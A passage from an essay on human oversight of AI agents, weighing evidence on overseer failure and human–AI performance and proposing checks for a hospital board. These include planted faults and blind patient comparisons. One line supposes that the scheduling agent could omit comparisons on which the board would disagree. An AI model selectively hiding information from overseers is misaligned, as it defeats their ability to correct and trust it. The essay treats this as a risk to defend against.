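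The EDPS checklist is a partial step towards testing, since it recommends recording how many errors overseers detect and how often they override the system. But it is a self-assessment tool, and the EDPS says it is not meant to establish compliance. In the United States, Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that public bodies should test whether officials still detect failures after repeated exposure to a system. For example, a nurse might catch most of an agent's faults in her first week with it but very few in her second year.

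### The objection that oversight excuses bad systems

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies, which let governments use risky algorithms as long as a person supervises them. But the evidence suggests that people can't supervise them well. Requiring supervision therefore makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable without making it safer, and when the algorithm harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the supervisor.

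Australia's "Robodebt" scheme fits this description. From 2016 to 2019, the government compared tax records with the income welfare recipients had reported, and sent debt notices where the two differed. The EDPS writes that staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but that many passed them without proper review because internal targets rewarded volume. The developers of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, likewise relied on doctors to catch its errors, but many doctors had too little time or understanding of the system to do so.

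Green would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposed would work. The public could then review the proposal and reject it.

Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it doesn't rely on overseers alone. Other articles cover accuracy, robustness and risk management, and Article 14 particularly targets the risks that remain. The EDPS checklist also advises against putting a system into production if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. If regulators enforce the other articles, these measures partly answer the charge that oversight legitimises bad systems. The charge about blame remains, because an investigator can still ask why the nurse approved the plan.

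Green's argument is strongest against oversight that nobody has tested. If a hospital had measured its reviewers and found that they caught most planted faults, it would have the kind of evidence he asks for. His proposal also makes sense where there is a capability gap. A hospital has months to evaluate an agent before buying it and can hire specialists to help, whereas its board has a few days to evaluate each plan. But the results may not hold after the supplier updates the model, so the hospital would need to repeat the evaluation.

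### The objection that people make good systems worse

If an agent is better than its overseers, their corrections may do more harm than good. The best-known evidence is *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), in which Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. People working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. According to the summary in *Confirmation bias* (2025), combinations tended to lose performance on tasks that involved making a decision and gain on tasks that involved creating something. They usually did worse than the AI alone if the AI was better than the people, and better than either alone if the people were better. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction.

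Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since covered 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The table gives the average differences, measured in standard deviations so that tasks with different scoring can be compared.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
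| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of −0.35 means that an average result from the combination beats only about 36% of results from the better party alone. The 95% interval runs from −0.52 to −0.18. The more recent comparison with the better party uses only 171 of the 1,955 measurements, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Results also varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any one workplace.

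*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) argues that the experiments gave people too little chance to learn. In the 2024 collection, a typical study had one session of about 30 trials with no practice, and only 14% of studies told participants in any condition whether answers were right. When people received explanations from the AI but no such feedback, people and AI together performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people received both explanations and feedback, the pair performed 0.30 standard deviations better, although the interval for that estimate includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the pattern.

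The results suggest that people should not routinely adjust the work of an agent that is better than they are. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work between them, though this too is only a correlation. Under such a division, the hospital's agent would decide the shifts and the board would choose between groups of patients.

The experiments don't show that people should give up the ability to stop the agent. They measured average performance on ordinary cases, and a session of 30 trials will almost never include a rare disaster. Suppose the board's changes to weekly plans postpone two extra operations a week, or 104 a year. Suppose also that once in 20 years the agent fails so badly that stopping it in time would prevent 4,000 postponements, an average of 200 a year. If the board has probability q of noticing the failure in time, its oversight prevents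 an average of 200q postponements a year. Oversight therefore prevents more postponements than it causes only if q is above 52%. If the board stopped adjusting routine plans but kept watching for serious failures, the only downside would be the time this took, and a much lower q would justify it.

Averages also don't establish what the agent should aim for. The experiments could score people and AI because each task had a measure of success. A board may be right to redirect the agent from eye patients to hip patients even if that lowers the number of operations.

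### What the hospital board could do

The board could begin with measures that don't depend on its members' attention. Software would reject any plan that broke the rules on staffing or theatre use. The agent would make small, reversible changes by itself, and the nurse would review up to 36 of the riskiest proposals a day. She could halt the agent, and her manager would not penalize her for overriding it in good faith.

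There is good evidence for having people make their own judgment before they see an agent's, but no board member can draw up a whole plan before the meeting. Members can judge smaller questions, though. Each Thursday the human planner could draw ten pairs of patients at random from the waiting list, remove their names, and ask each member to write down who in each pair should be treated first. The planner would show them the agent's order only after they had answered. The exercise would take about 20 minutes and produce 520 comparisons a year, enough to reveal that the agent regularly put long operations last. The planner should draw the pairs because the agent could leave out the ones on which the board would disagree.

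If the board found such a pattern, it would change the priorities in the agent's settings and check whether the next plans reflected the change. It would also look at how earlier plans had turned out, including for the patients who had waited longest. Berger and colleagues' results suggest that this feedback could help, but they caution that people learn less when feedback is late or noisy, as the hospital's often would be.

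The planner would add a fault to the board's papers once a month and remove it after the vote. Twelve tests a year are too few to measure a good board's detection rate precisely, but they can show that a board is performing poorly. If members caught only 2 of the 12 faults, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate would run from about 2% to 48%. The board should then stop relying on its own reading of the plans and pay a specialist to check them.

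The quarterly rehearsal would cost the most, and there is little evidence that it preserves skill. But board members would learn from the rehearsal, before voting on the agent's renewal, roughly how many operations the hospital would have to postpone if it switched the agent off.
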